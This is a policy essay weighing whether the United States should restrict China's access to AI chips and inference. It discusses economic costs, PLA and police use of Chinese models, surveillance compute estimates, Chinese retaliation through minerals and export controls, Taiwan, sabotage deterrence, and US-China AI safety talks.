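A chip that doesn't go to China can be used elsewhere, so the world loses less than China does. The same square-root rule gives a rough idea of how much less. By the shares in RAND's chart, the United States has a little over six times China's computing power and an economy about one and a half times as large, so it has about four times as much computing power for each dollar of output. Under the rule, an extra chip is worth about twice as much in China as in America, so sending it to America instead recovers about half of what China loses.

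That estimate assumes a chip does equally good work in China and the United States. American companies may get more from each chip, because their models are better. Models launched outside China since 2026 cost about 8.7 times as much to use as Chinese ones, and customers still pay for them, though some of the difference is profit. If a chip running an American model produces twice as much value as the same chip running a Chinese one, the world loses nothing on average when the chip goes to the United States instead of China.

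Limits would also hurt American companies that use Chinese models. Chan points out that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and that a growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups build on Chinese open models. American exporters would sell less if China's economy grew more slowly. Some American manufacturers would be glad if the Chinese factories they compete with had fewer agents, but their customers would pay more.

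### Countries that rely on Chinese models

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that people in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Its market share is 11–14% in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026), and it tends to be popular where it is the default chatbot on Chinese phones. The chatbot is free, so users don't need a credit card.

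A shortage in China would affect these countries differently depending on how they get their AI. A company in Nairobi that has already downloaded a Chinese model could keep running it on whatever chips it has. Someone using DeepSeek's free app probably depends on chips in China and competes with Chinese users for them. In a shortage, DeepSeek could slow the service, limit it or charge for it. Prices have already risen for companies that pay by the token.

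Future models are a larger concern. If Chinese developers have less computing power, they will probably publish fewer good models, or keep them private to earn back their costs. A firm that then moved to a typical non-Chinese model could pay about 8.7 times as much, or $8,700 a month instead of $1,000. That is the worst case, since Google, OpenAI and Nvidia also publish open models, as Chan notes, and the cheapest non-Chinese services cost much less than the average. Still, the people who would pay more live in countries where AI use is already low. Microsoft found that 15.4% of working-age people in the Global South used AI in early 2026, compared with 27.5% in the Global North.

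If Washington barred chip sales to China, data centres in Europe, India or the Gulf could get chips sooner. But Malaysia would probably lose on balance, because much of its industry depends on Chinese customers and it also needs licences for its own chips under the November rule.

### Jobs that automation would have taken

The estimates so far treat every gain in output as a benefit. But some of the gain comes from doing the same work with fewer people, and workers who lose their jobs to agents may never get a share of the extra income. A shortage of inference would delay those job losses as well as the gains.

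In the middle case, AI raises China's output by 1.5% over five years. If companies produced the same amount as before and cut staff instead, they would need roughly 10 million to 20 million fewer workers, out of about 730 million. Blocking half of the inference would keep 3 million to 6 million of those people in their jobs for the time being. That is an upper limit, because companies would almost certainly use some of the savings to produce more.

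Whether companies cut jobs or add them depends on demand. In software, where AI has changed work most, American companies have hired more people as code became cheaper to write. Microsoft reports that the number of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5% in 2025 to a record of about 2.2 million, and was about 4% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier. The *International AI Safety Report* says that jobs or wages can rise when demand grows at least as fast as productivity, and that companies may cut either when it doesn't.

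Demand in China is weak, as the IMF warned in its latest review, and overall prices have been falling. An agent that lets a factory make more goods is less useful when the factory can't sell what it already makes, so Chinese companies may be more likely than American ones to use AI to cut staff. Agents would become more useful to China over time because its workforce is ageing and shrinking. The IMF has suggested raising the retirement age further, and agents could do some of the work that retiring people leave behind. A few years' delay now would therefore cost China less than the same delay in the 2030s, when it will have fewer workers to spare.

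## Does wide economic use of AI strengthen China's army and police?

Many Americans would accept those losses if limiting inference weakened the Chinese army and police. Civilian AI could strengthen them in three ways. The army and police can use the same models and data centres as Chinese businesses. With more chips in the country, they can run more agents at once to break into computers or watch people. Over time, a more productive economy can also pay for and equip a stronger military.

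### What the army asks for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests to suppliers. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick analysed thousands of AI-related requests for CSET, covering the past three years. PLA units wanted models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. In one notice from August 2025, the PLA sought a DeepSeek system to translate, analyse flight paths and compare images. In others, it wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles or run "psychological attack" systems. In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, a unit in Anhui province was seeking a cyber range (a place to practise hacking) where the model would support "intelligent attack".

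In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the CCP published a joint investigation that included newer requests. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), one from May was for four families of commercial models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, to run on a military network with no internet connection. Another was for a model to help write medical records. The committees also reported, with "moderate confidence", that repeated visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people associated with a military cyber-intelligence unit pointed to a channel between the unit and the company.

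These are open-weight models, so the army could download them even if no Chinese factory used AI. Wide commercial use helps the army only indirectly, by bringing developers money and customers who find faults in the models.

Chinese military researchers also use American models to train their own. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published in Military Times as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), found widespread use of distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger one's answers. One PLA unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise military software, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to work inside its own network. Another team shrank an image model until it could run on a drone that had lost contact with its operators. A distilled model gains only some of the stronger model's abilities, but a limit on data-centre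 chips would hardly affect models small enough to run on a drone.

### How much the notices prove

A notice records what a unit wants, but the unit may never receive it, or it may not work. The House committees identified no live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek. They also describe a cyber range in the same words as the Anhui notice, so both sources may refer to the same project.

Procurement records naming DeepSeek are few compared with everything else the army buys. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of documents naming DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. If "dozens" means 50, that is about one notice in 90,000. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that Reuters also saw demand for Huawei chips in military records but could not verify all of Cheung and Lau's tenders.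 The army has no reason to advertise its most sensitive purchases, though, so the public record probably leaves out the ones that matter most.

The hardware orders are also modest. A PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 to study how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. A unit sought 10 million core hours of supercomputer time in 2024, which a cluster with 10,000 processor cores could supply in six weeks. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, but say they cannot judge the scale of use. These requests are enough to refute Huang's claim that the Chinese army has no use for Nvidia's chips. They are far from enough to support the claim by Matt Pottinger, a former White House adviser on Asia quoted in Telegraph India, that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation.

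Some military models need very little computing hardware. China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes a planning and intelligence model with 130 billion parameters that apparently runs on six Huawei chips. This is plausible, since the parameters take up 260 gigabytes at two bytes each and the six chips have 384 gigabytes of memory.

PLA specialists disagree about DeepSeek. Aircraft designers and researchers at the National University of Defense Technology have promoted it. According to Cheung and Lau's sources, other specialists said that the largest model is too big for small unmanned vehicles and that a lighter one sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

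According to the July 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, China does not separate commercial from military AI. The best data on this are in CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, which covers 2,857 AI contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners were state-owned companies or research institutes tied to the army. Yet newer private suppliers won 764 contracts, more than either of those groups. The army clearly can buy from civilian firms, but it does so through individual contracts, and 1,222 of the 1,560 winners won only one.

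### Police, censors and courts

The best evidence that AI helps the Chinese government control people comes from the years before chatbots. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of 9,267 episodes of unrest across China with nearly 3 million government contracts (figures from ScienceBlog, *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*). Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and places that bought more of it had less unrest later. Facial recognition runs on small models, so a shortage of advanced chips would not have prevented this.

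Censorship is more closely connected to ordinary business. Chinese law makes companies police what their users post and what their chatbots answer, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell smaller firms AI tools to do it. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this market has made censorship cheaper and faster. AI now does much of the work, but more than 100 job advertisements showed that companies still hire people to make the political judgements. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaigning group, paid for the study, but the advertisements are public.

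In other areas the state has had to pay for AI that companies would not supply. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly to monitor what people say in them, because so few customers want those languages. The government is therefore funding its own models to do this monitoring. It is also pushing courts to use AI to recommend judgements and sentences. Cheung and Lau found mostly pilot projects among the police, and officers use DeepSeek mainly to draft documents.

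### How many chips it takes to watch a country

Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed human enforcers, which limits their power, and that powerful AI may remove that need. If so, the supply of chips might become the new limit, and withholding them would protect Chinese people from their government.

If each of China's 1.1 billion internet users wrote 2,000 tokens a day and the state had a large model read all of it, the model would read 2.2 trillion tokens a day. At the earlier round figure of 170 million tokens a day per H100-equivalent, this would take roughly 13,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.7% of the computing power ChinaTalk counted inside China. Models need less computing power to read tokens than to write them, so the true number is probably lower. Washington could not create a chip shortage severe enough to prevent this, which supports Patel's suspicion that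 controlling a population takes few chips.

A large model watching video from 100 million cameras, at one image a second per camera and 250 tokens an image, would need 12.5 million H100-equivalents, about seven times what China has at home. Even if processing the images took a tenth as much computing power, it would use 70% of the country's chips. Police avoid this by using small models to pick out faces and number plates and sending on only a few images. A limit on total computing power could therefore stop the state from using a capable model to watch everyone all the time, but the surveillance it already does, which takes less computing power, would continue.

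Hacking also benefits from scale. On the same assumptions, an agent that writes 50 tokens a second uses a fortieth of a chip, so 90,000 chips could run 3.6 million agents. More agents will find more software flaws, as Patel argued to Huang. But the quality of the model decides whether any of the agents succeed. The House committees report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu built its model while under American sanctions and short of chips.

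### Ding's argument about great powers

The most ambitious argument that wide economic use of AI strengthens a country's military draws on economic history. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies. Such a technology, like electricity, keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and makes other technologies more productive. An older theory holds that countries rise by dominating a few new industries and earning exceptional profits there before others catch up.

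*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises the book before criticising it. Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because it had many mechanics and engineers who could put machines to work across its industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the best chemists, but America overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s and seemed about to overtake America, but America spread computers more widely and had a productivity boom in the 1990s. Ding explains the differences mainly by training, from night lectures for British mechanics to American degrees in computer science. He also finds support in a statistical comparison of a larger group of countries.

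If Ding is right, slowing the spread of AI through Chinese firms would do more to preserve America's position than staying a few months ahead in frontier models. China's strategy, which JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes as a bet on widespread adoption, would also be better than one focused on frontier models. But Ding doesn't recommend denying China anything. He thinks America is well placed to spread AI faster and that its officials worry too much about leaks. He recommends that it train more engineers and keep admitting Chinese students.

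Ding's reviewers doubt how well his theory can guide policy. Drezner argues that nobody can be sure which technologies are general-purpose until they have spread, and that the gains arrive decades later, after the officials who made the decisions have left office. Wei and Solingen object that Ding identifies good training institutions mainly by their results. They also ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers so quickly. That would matter a great deal here, because a country that could use AI in place of engineers would need fewer trained people and more computing power.

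Kang thinks the Japanese case has a simpler explanation. Japan had far fewer people than America, so it would have needed a much higher income per person to match America's total output, whereas China needs only a quarter of America's income per person. Ding answers that power depends on both the size of an economy and its efficiency, and he multiplies the two. At its peak Japan had 71% of America's output and 85% of its output per person, which gives 60% of America's power. China has about 65% of America's output but only about 16% of its output per person, which gives roughly 10%. By this measure Japan was a much stronger challenger than China is, although comparing the two countries' armed forces would surely suggest the opposite.

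### From a richer economy to a stronger army

Ding and Dafoe extend the theory to war in their 2023 article *Engines of power*. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes an army in many small ways over decades, and also helps it by making the factories that supply it more productive. Armies backed by strong civilian industry therefore gain most. Russia was the first to jam an enemy's radio signals in battle, in 1904. But its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and its army made much less use of electricity than Britain's. Russia did keep up with Britain in submarines, which needed no such industry, so general backwardness does not fully explain why its army lagged in using electricity.

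*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) also compares AI to electricity. Ding and Dafoe cite it for the opposing view, that technologies with large private markets spread quickly from leaders to followers and narrow the gap between armies. The PLA was asking for DeepSeek's model within two months, which fits that view, but asking for a model is a much smaller step than reorganising an army around it.

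The military case for a temporary limit on China's use of AI is hard to make whether AI strengthens armies slowly or quickly. China's chip shortage may last until the early 2030s. If AI strengthens armies as slowly as electricity did, delaying its use in Chinese offices by a few years will make little difference to the balance of power. Anthropic expects much faster change and says a government could field a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. In that case the danger comes from the best models and has little to do with office use.

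The effect on military budgets would be small too. In the worked example's middle case, China loses $88 billion in the fifth year if it loses half its inference. If China spends 2% of its output on its armed forces, or about $400 billion, their budget would fall by less than $2 billion. Beijing could make that up by raising the share from 2% to 2.01%. Even in the high case, the budget would fall by about $6 billion. Slower research would add to these losses, and lost discoveries might matter more to an army than lost revenue, but nobody has measured how much.

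### Who runs out first

A limit on China's total computing power affects the army only if the army has to share in the shortage. Suppose the army, police and intelligence services need 5% of the computing power inside China, about 90,000 H100-equivalents, and Beijing supplies them first. The table shows what happens as Washington reduces China's computing power from a starting level of 100 units.

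| Cut | Units left | State gets | Everyone else gets | Everyone else's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 5 | 70 | 26% |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 45 | 53% |
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 95% |
| 96% | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |

A cut in China's AI chips would not reduce the state's use of AI until it passed 95%, by which time hospitals, banks and factories would have no AI at all. Washington can't cut nearly that much, because China will keep the chips it already has. This seriously weakens the military case for a broad limit. If chips move easily between civilian and military work, as supporters of that case assume, Beijing can move them to the army when they are scarce.

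Nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether 5% is right. The documented orders suggest that the peacetime share is much lower. A war could push it much higher, because the army would want agents constantly sorting satellite images, planning strikes and attacking networks. If the state wanted 40%, halving the stock of chips would still leave it fully supplied, but everyone else would lose 83% of their supply, and some of them run power grids, ports and weapons factories that the army depends on. Beijing would have to choose between military agents and the industry behind them well before it ran out of chips. A smaller stock of chips could therefore hamper China in a long war, even if it made no difference in peacetime.

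The 5% also leaves out the computing power used to build the models. McFaul and Bresnick point out that China's best models seem to come from commercial laboratories rather than the government, so anything that slows the laboratories slows the army too. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military also credits the commercial and academic sectors with narrowing the gap, according to DefenseScoop (2025). A general chip shortage does not reliably slow the laboratories, since Tencent protected its own model from one and Alibaba did not. A rule against large clusters would hinder the laboratories more directly and take fewer chips from everyone else, but it would not remove the models that the army has already downloaded.

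Assuming strict priority may also overstate Beijing's ability to direct chips to the army and police. The laboratory that wanted 16 H100s had to advertise for them, and the unit that wanted supercomputer time went to an outside supplier. DeepSeek, whose models the army keeps requesting, reportedly received far fewer Huawei chips than its founder wanted. A county police bureau with a tight budget probably pays the same rising token prices as everyone else. Suppose Beijing protects half of the state's 5% and leaves the other half to compete on equal terms with everyone else. Halving the total would then take away about a quarter of the state's computing power and 51% of everyone else's.

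If the state had no priority, it and the rest of China would each lose half their chips. Washington would still have to withhold 19 chips from the rest of China for every one it kept from the state. Beijing could also restore its officials' priority by ordering cloud companies to serve them first, and it already decides which companies may bring H200s into the mainland. Local police and ordinary army units would probably be least able to get such treatment. The missile forces and cyber-intelligence units, which worry Washington most, would be the last to run short.

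## How would China respond?

Besides deciding who gets scarce chips first, Beijing could make its own chips faster, withhold goods that the United States needs, bargain, or use force or sabotage. It has already tried making chips faster, withholding goods and bargaining. It has not tried force or sabotage, so arguments about those rest almost entirely on reasoning rather than past cases.

### Plans older than the controls

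China wanted to make its own chips long before Washington limited its access to American ones. Its government called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors in 2006. In 2015 it published targets for chipmaking machines, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Chinese firms were to supply 30% of the machines for 20–14-nanometre chips by 2025, and China was to build its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines by 2030. EUV machines print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which supports the controls, concludes in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that American policy did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency.

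American controls could still have sped up China's move away from American technology. Chinese attitudes changed in April 2018, when Washington stopped American firms from selling chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. A year later YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, began removing American technology from its factories, and more than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at that point, so it was acting out of fear of future ones.

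A second CSIS analysis, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, puts much more weight on the controls. It reports that Chinese firms supplied only 10–15% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China before the controls tightened. They supplied 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, which beat the government's target. The state had supported Chinese toolmakers since 2014, but few chipmakers wanted their machines. Officials had also pressed Chinese firms for decades to buy Chinese chips, but the firms were reluctant because foreign chips generally performed better. The controls gave both groups their own reason to buy Chinese products, because foreign suppliers might have to stop supplying them at any time.

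Stockpiling may explain part of that jump. Chinese chipmakers bought extra foreign machines in case Washington banned them, which first lowers the Chinese share and then raises it. Suppose a chipmaker needs 100 machines a year and buys 15 from Chinese firms. If it expects a ban and buys 135 foreign machines this year instead of 85, the Chinese share falls to 10%. Next year it needs only 35 more foreign machines, so the Chinese share rises to 30%, though Chinese firms have sold no more than before. The first CSIS paper puts the share at 9.6% in 2023, and in July 2024 the heads of two Dutch equipment makers said they expected Chinese customers to buy less soon. Stockpiling probably doesn't explain the whole jump, because CSIS found in 2025 that many American toolmakers' sales to China were still rising. The companies said sales would have grown much faster if Chinese customers had not been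 switching away from their machines.

### Separating the controls from the plans

Comparing China before and after 2022 can't isolate the effect of the controls, because China's older plans were also under way. A better method is to compare technologies that Washington restricted with similar ones that it did not. If the Chinese share rose from 10% to 30% for restricted machines and from 10% to 25% for unrestricted ones, the controls would explain only about five points of the 20-point rise for restricted machines.

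*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) uses this kind of comparison for patents. In the fields that American restrictions affected, Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9–40% compared with those at the European and international patent offices. The study measures the effect on where Chinese firms apply for patents, not on how many chips they make.

The nearest equivalent for chips is a 2024 review by Bernstein Research, which the first CSIS paper cites. It found China likely to beat its 2015 targets for designing and manufacturing chips but to miss those for equipment and materials. CSIS concludes that progress depended mainly on each technology's complexity, not on how strictly Washington controlled it. China also came to dominate solar cells, and the machines that make them, without American controls to provoke it. But the YMTC case is a reason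 for caution. If companies replace American technology before any controls apply to them, the controls affect unrestricted fields too, and the comparison will understate their effect.

The controls make Chinese firms more eager to replace foreign technology, but they also take away help that made replacing it easier. Until October 2022, Americans could generally advise Chinese toolmakers and sell them critical parts. Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after that date, though slightly more slowly afterwards. CSIS considers it a plausible explanation that Chinese enthusiasm was already close to its maximum, so the later controls mostly took away help.

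If so, refusing China more AI chips would add little to Beijing's own effort. The government already keeps most H200s out, and Huawei is short of memory, not customers. Refusal would have more effect on companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which still prefer Nvidia and would have to commit to Chinese chips permanently. Selling to China would probably not slow the effort either. FDD notes that Chinese state media kept warning against reliance on American chips after Trump allowed H20 sales in 2025.

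### Minerals as a weapon

China can do more immediate harm by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside car motors, robots and missile guidance systems. China mined 60% of the world's rare earths for magnets in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

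Its recent restrictions on minerals followed different kinds of American action:

| Date | American action | Chinese action |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment | Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States |
| April 2025 | Tariffs on most of the world | Export licences for seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Affiliates Rule, covering subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Much wider rare-earth controls, with others on battery technology and industrial diamonds |
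| November 2026 | Licences for renting large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese firms | Threat of countermeasures |

The December 2024 ban is the clearest case of China responding to a chip control, and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that most observers saw it that way. The reason for the April 2025 licences is disputed. Triolo counts them as a response to the chip controls, while CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* attributes them to the tariffs. The timing supports the tariff explanation, but Triolo adds that Beijing had been preparing the licensing system since 2022. China may have developed the system because of US chip policy and then used it because of the tariffs.

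China's October 2025 controls came ten days after the US Affiliates Rule took effect. That rule extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of, which included many Chinese businesses. The two governments agreed to a truce three weeks later. The law firm Wiley writes in *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal* that the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule "in return" for China delaying its new controls.

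The rest of the bargain was wider. By the account in White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China also promised to:

- issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, so that approved buyers need not apply for each shipment;
- drop the tariffs it had imposed in retaliation since March 2025;
- end its investigations of American chip companies;
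- buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028.

The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspended measures against Chinese shipping for a year. It made no promise about AI chips.

China's retaliation worked, because Washington suspended an export control to get minerals flowing again. China also gave up less than the White House announced. The April 2025 licences stayed in place, and two weeks after the deal, exporters told NDTV Profit (*China, US Still To Agree On Rare Earth Deal Weeks After Talks*) that nothing had changed in practice. A year later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still urging Beijing to "fully and immediately" keep its promises. China still forbids exports of gallium and similar minerals for American military use.

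Triolo expects China's control of these minerals to constrain American policy for a decade, whereas some officials hope to reduce the dependence within a year. If he is right, the constraint could outlast China's shortage of AI chips. Washington would then be trying to limit computing power in a country that could shut down American car plants. Cutting off supplies also hurts Beijing, because it gives other countries a reason to build their own refineries.

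The most recent example is the November 2026 rule on renting chips. China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). But the day after these threats Xi embraced Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, and a week after them China extended its suspension of the 2024 mineral ban until 27 January 2027.

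Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, explained this restraint in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. She thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best protection against officials who want tighter controls, and would lose that protection if it cut off rare earths. Beijing may also be waiting, since the trade truce expires on 10 January and data centres have until mid-February to get their licences. Analysts who spoke to CNA expect China to answer further restrictions in kind. China's mild reaction to a rule it hopes to negotiate away is poor evidence of how it would respond to a settled policy of inference denial.

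### China's draft controls on AI

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of export-restricted technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out which would be banned and which would need a licence. The bans would cover, among other things, some AI-written malicious code and models trained on the data that China considers most sensitive. Firms would need licences to export some chip designs, technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, and the weights and source code of the largest or best models.

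A model would need a licence if its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranked in the world's top ten on certain measures. No published Chinese model has reached the first threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest took about a fifth of that much computation. Four Chinese models have passed the second threshold, and more will soon.

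The draft as it stands would do little harm to foreign users. Technology already published is exempt, and foreigners could still use restricted models through apps or over the internet. Firms releasing open models might qualify for automatic licences. But ChinaTalk points out that the registration form, already in use, includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing a model. Beijing is at least collecting the information it would need to stop such releases.

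The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and the ban on malicious code fits that purpose. The list has also served as a bargaining tool. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms to it in 2020, after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless a US company bought its American business. ChinaTalk describes the list as a record of technologies that other countries depend on. The draft came a month before the American rule on rented chips, so it can't be retaliation for that rule. The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) quotes Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator now at the Asia Society, as saying that Beijing was "going full steam ahead" with export controls despite the truce.

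If China used these controls against the United States, it would keep its next good models from American start-ups and from the African and Asian users who rely on Chinese models. Chinese developers would also lose the popularity abroad that Beijing has been cultivating, so China has far more to lose this way than by withholding gallium.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, argues in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* that the controls might therefore make a war over Taiwan more likely. As long as China needs chips from Taiwan, a war that stopped production would hurt both China and the United States. If the controls push China to make its own chips, a war would hurt the United States more than China, and Chinese leaders might think they had less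 to lose by attacking.

The argument is coherent, but ICLE offers no data for it. Losing chips is only one of the harms China would suffer from an invasion, along with lost trade, sanctions and soldiers' deaths. China still imports large quantities of ordinary chips, and its factories rely on foreign machines and parts that a war would cut off.

Beijing would probably supply its army with AI first, so the argument that the controls make war less likely, by leaving the army short of AI and less confident of winning, is also weak.

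Timing may matter more, because a government has more reason to act early if it expects to fall further behind than if it expects to catch up. China's memory chip shortage should ease from about 2028, so Beijing has reason to wait if the limits are temporary, but would have less if Washington meant to keep tightening them. A blockade of Taiwan would also cut off most of America's supply of new AI chips, and it becomes more tempting to Beijing as American power comes to depend on those chips.

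These arguments are inferences, and there is no public evidence that chip policy has changed China's plans for Taiwan in either direction. Commersant reported that Xi warned Trump in May 2026 that their countries could come into conflict if they mishandled the island, but Chinese leaders gave such warnings long before the chip controls. China hasn't attacked Taiwan since 2022, which proves little because it hadn't attacked in the decades before either.

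### Sabotage

The best-known prediction of sabotage is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that states would fear a rival's superintelligent AI because it would either give the rival lasting dominance or escape its control. Either outcome would threaten a state's survival, so no great power would let another approach superintelligence without acting. It would first spy, then secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, and if that failed it might attack data centres or their power supplies. Because data centres are large and vulnerable, every power would know that its own bid for dominance could be wrecked, and would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

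If they are right, a very successful denial policy would be dangerous, because it would create the wide American lead that they expect China to attack. But their argument is about the most capable models, not AI in Chinese shops. Even if China could run as many chatbots as it liked, Beijing would still have a motive to attack if American laboratories were close to superintelligence.

The prediction also has no precedent, since no state is known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project for this purpose. The nuclear analogy is weakest on warning, because a missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and nobody can say when a rival is about to become dominant. Destroying one data centre would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere. An attack on American soil would also risk war with a nuclear power, although covert hacking would carry less of that risk and is becoming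 easier as models get better at it.

China is more likely to step up theft of trade secrets than to attack. The evidence of theft is much better, and stricter limits make the secrets more valuable. The CSIS study of chip-equipment makers reports state-backed Chinese cyberattacks on these companies. It also cites a Dutch newspaper's report that a former ASML employee who stole trade secrets later worked for Huawei.

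### What chip access has bought

American officials have tried trading chips for minerals. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as part of an agreement over rare-earth magnets. Less than three months later, Beijing announced its widest rare-earth controls yet, so any concession the United States gained by allowing the sales did not last.

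There is no clear sign that China demanded chips in exchange for talks about AI. In May 2026 Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s shortly before Trump went to Beijing, where he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Beijing then kept most of the chips out, which would be odd if it had agreed to the talks to get them, though the timing would fit such a trade. In September the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported that Bessent said in November he wanted to build that channel and compare the two countries' methods of testing large models.

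Days later Washington issued the rule on rented chips. Trump and Xi still agreed on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If China cooperated only in exchange for access to chips, it should have pulled back after the rule. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in November 2024, two years into the chip controls and a few weeks before Biden tightened them again.

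The two countries have agreed on AI safety both while Washington was loosening its limits on chips and while it was tightening them. But none of these agreements obliges either country to slow its training, let in inspectors or delay a model, and both governments already wanted a way to prevent accidents. The record doesn't show whether China would accept more demanding terms in return for chips, because the United States doesn't appear to have offered that trade.

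Such an offer would have to include something Beijing wants, and Beijing has shown little interest in the H200. Trump has suggested that China might get Blackwells in two or three years anyway, which gives it less reason to make concessions for them now. Permission to rent advanced chips abroad might be worth more, since Chinese companies use them heavily. Rentals would also give Washington a faster threat. A ban on sales takes a few years to have its effect, as Chris McGuire, the former White House official, pointed out in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* (2026), while a cloud company can cut off a customer at once. His host, Sebastian Mallaby, doubted that American companies would know which accounts were Chinese. The November rule requires them to find out, and Washington could now grant the licences in return for, say, safety tests on new Chinese models.

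Trump may soon have less to offer. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, he won't be able to include Blackwell chips in a deal with Beijing for at least 18 months. The Democrats also won both chambers in the November elections, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that this leaves Trump less room to deliver what he promises. Chinese negotiators have little reason to make major concessions if he can't deliver his side of a deal.

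### Does a lead make talks easier?

Anthropic argues that a wide American lead would make it easier to be careful and to work with China on safety. A laboratory that is far ahead can hold back a risky model without being overtaken. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview to give software companies time to fix the flaws the model could find, and a longer lead over Zhipu would have given them more time. A country that is behind should also be more interested in rules that restrain the leader.

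Opponents of denial say it feeds a race in which both countries neglect safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that competitors soon erase any lead in AI, so racing without safeguards leaves a country less secure. A government that believes its lead is about to vanish may see every safety test as a dangerous delay.

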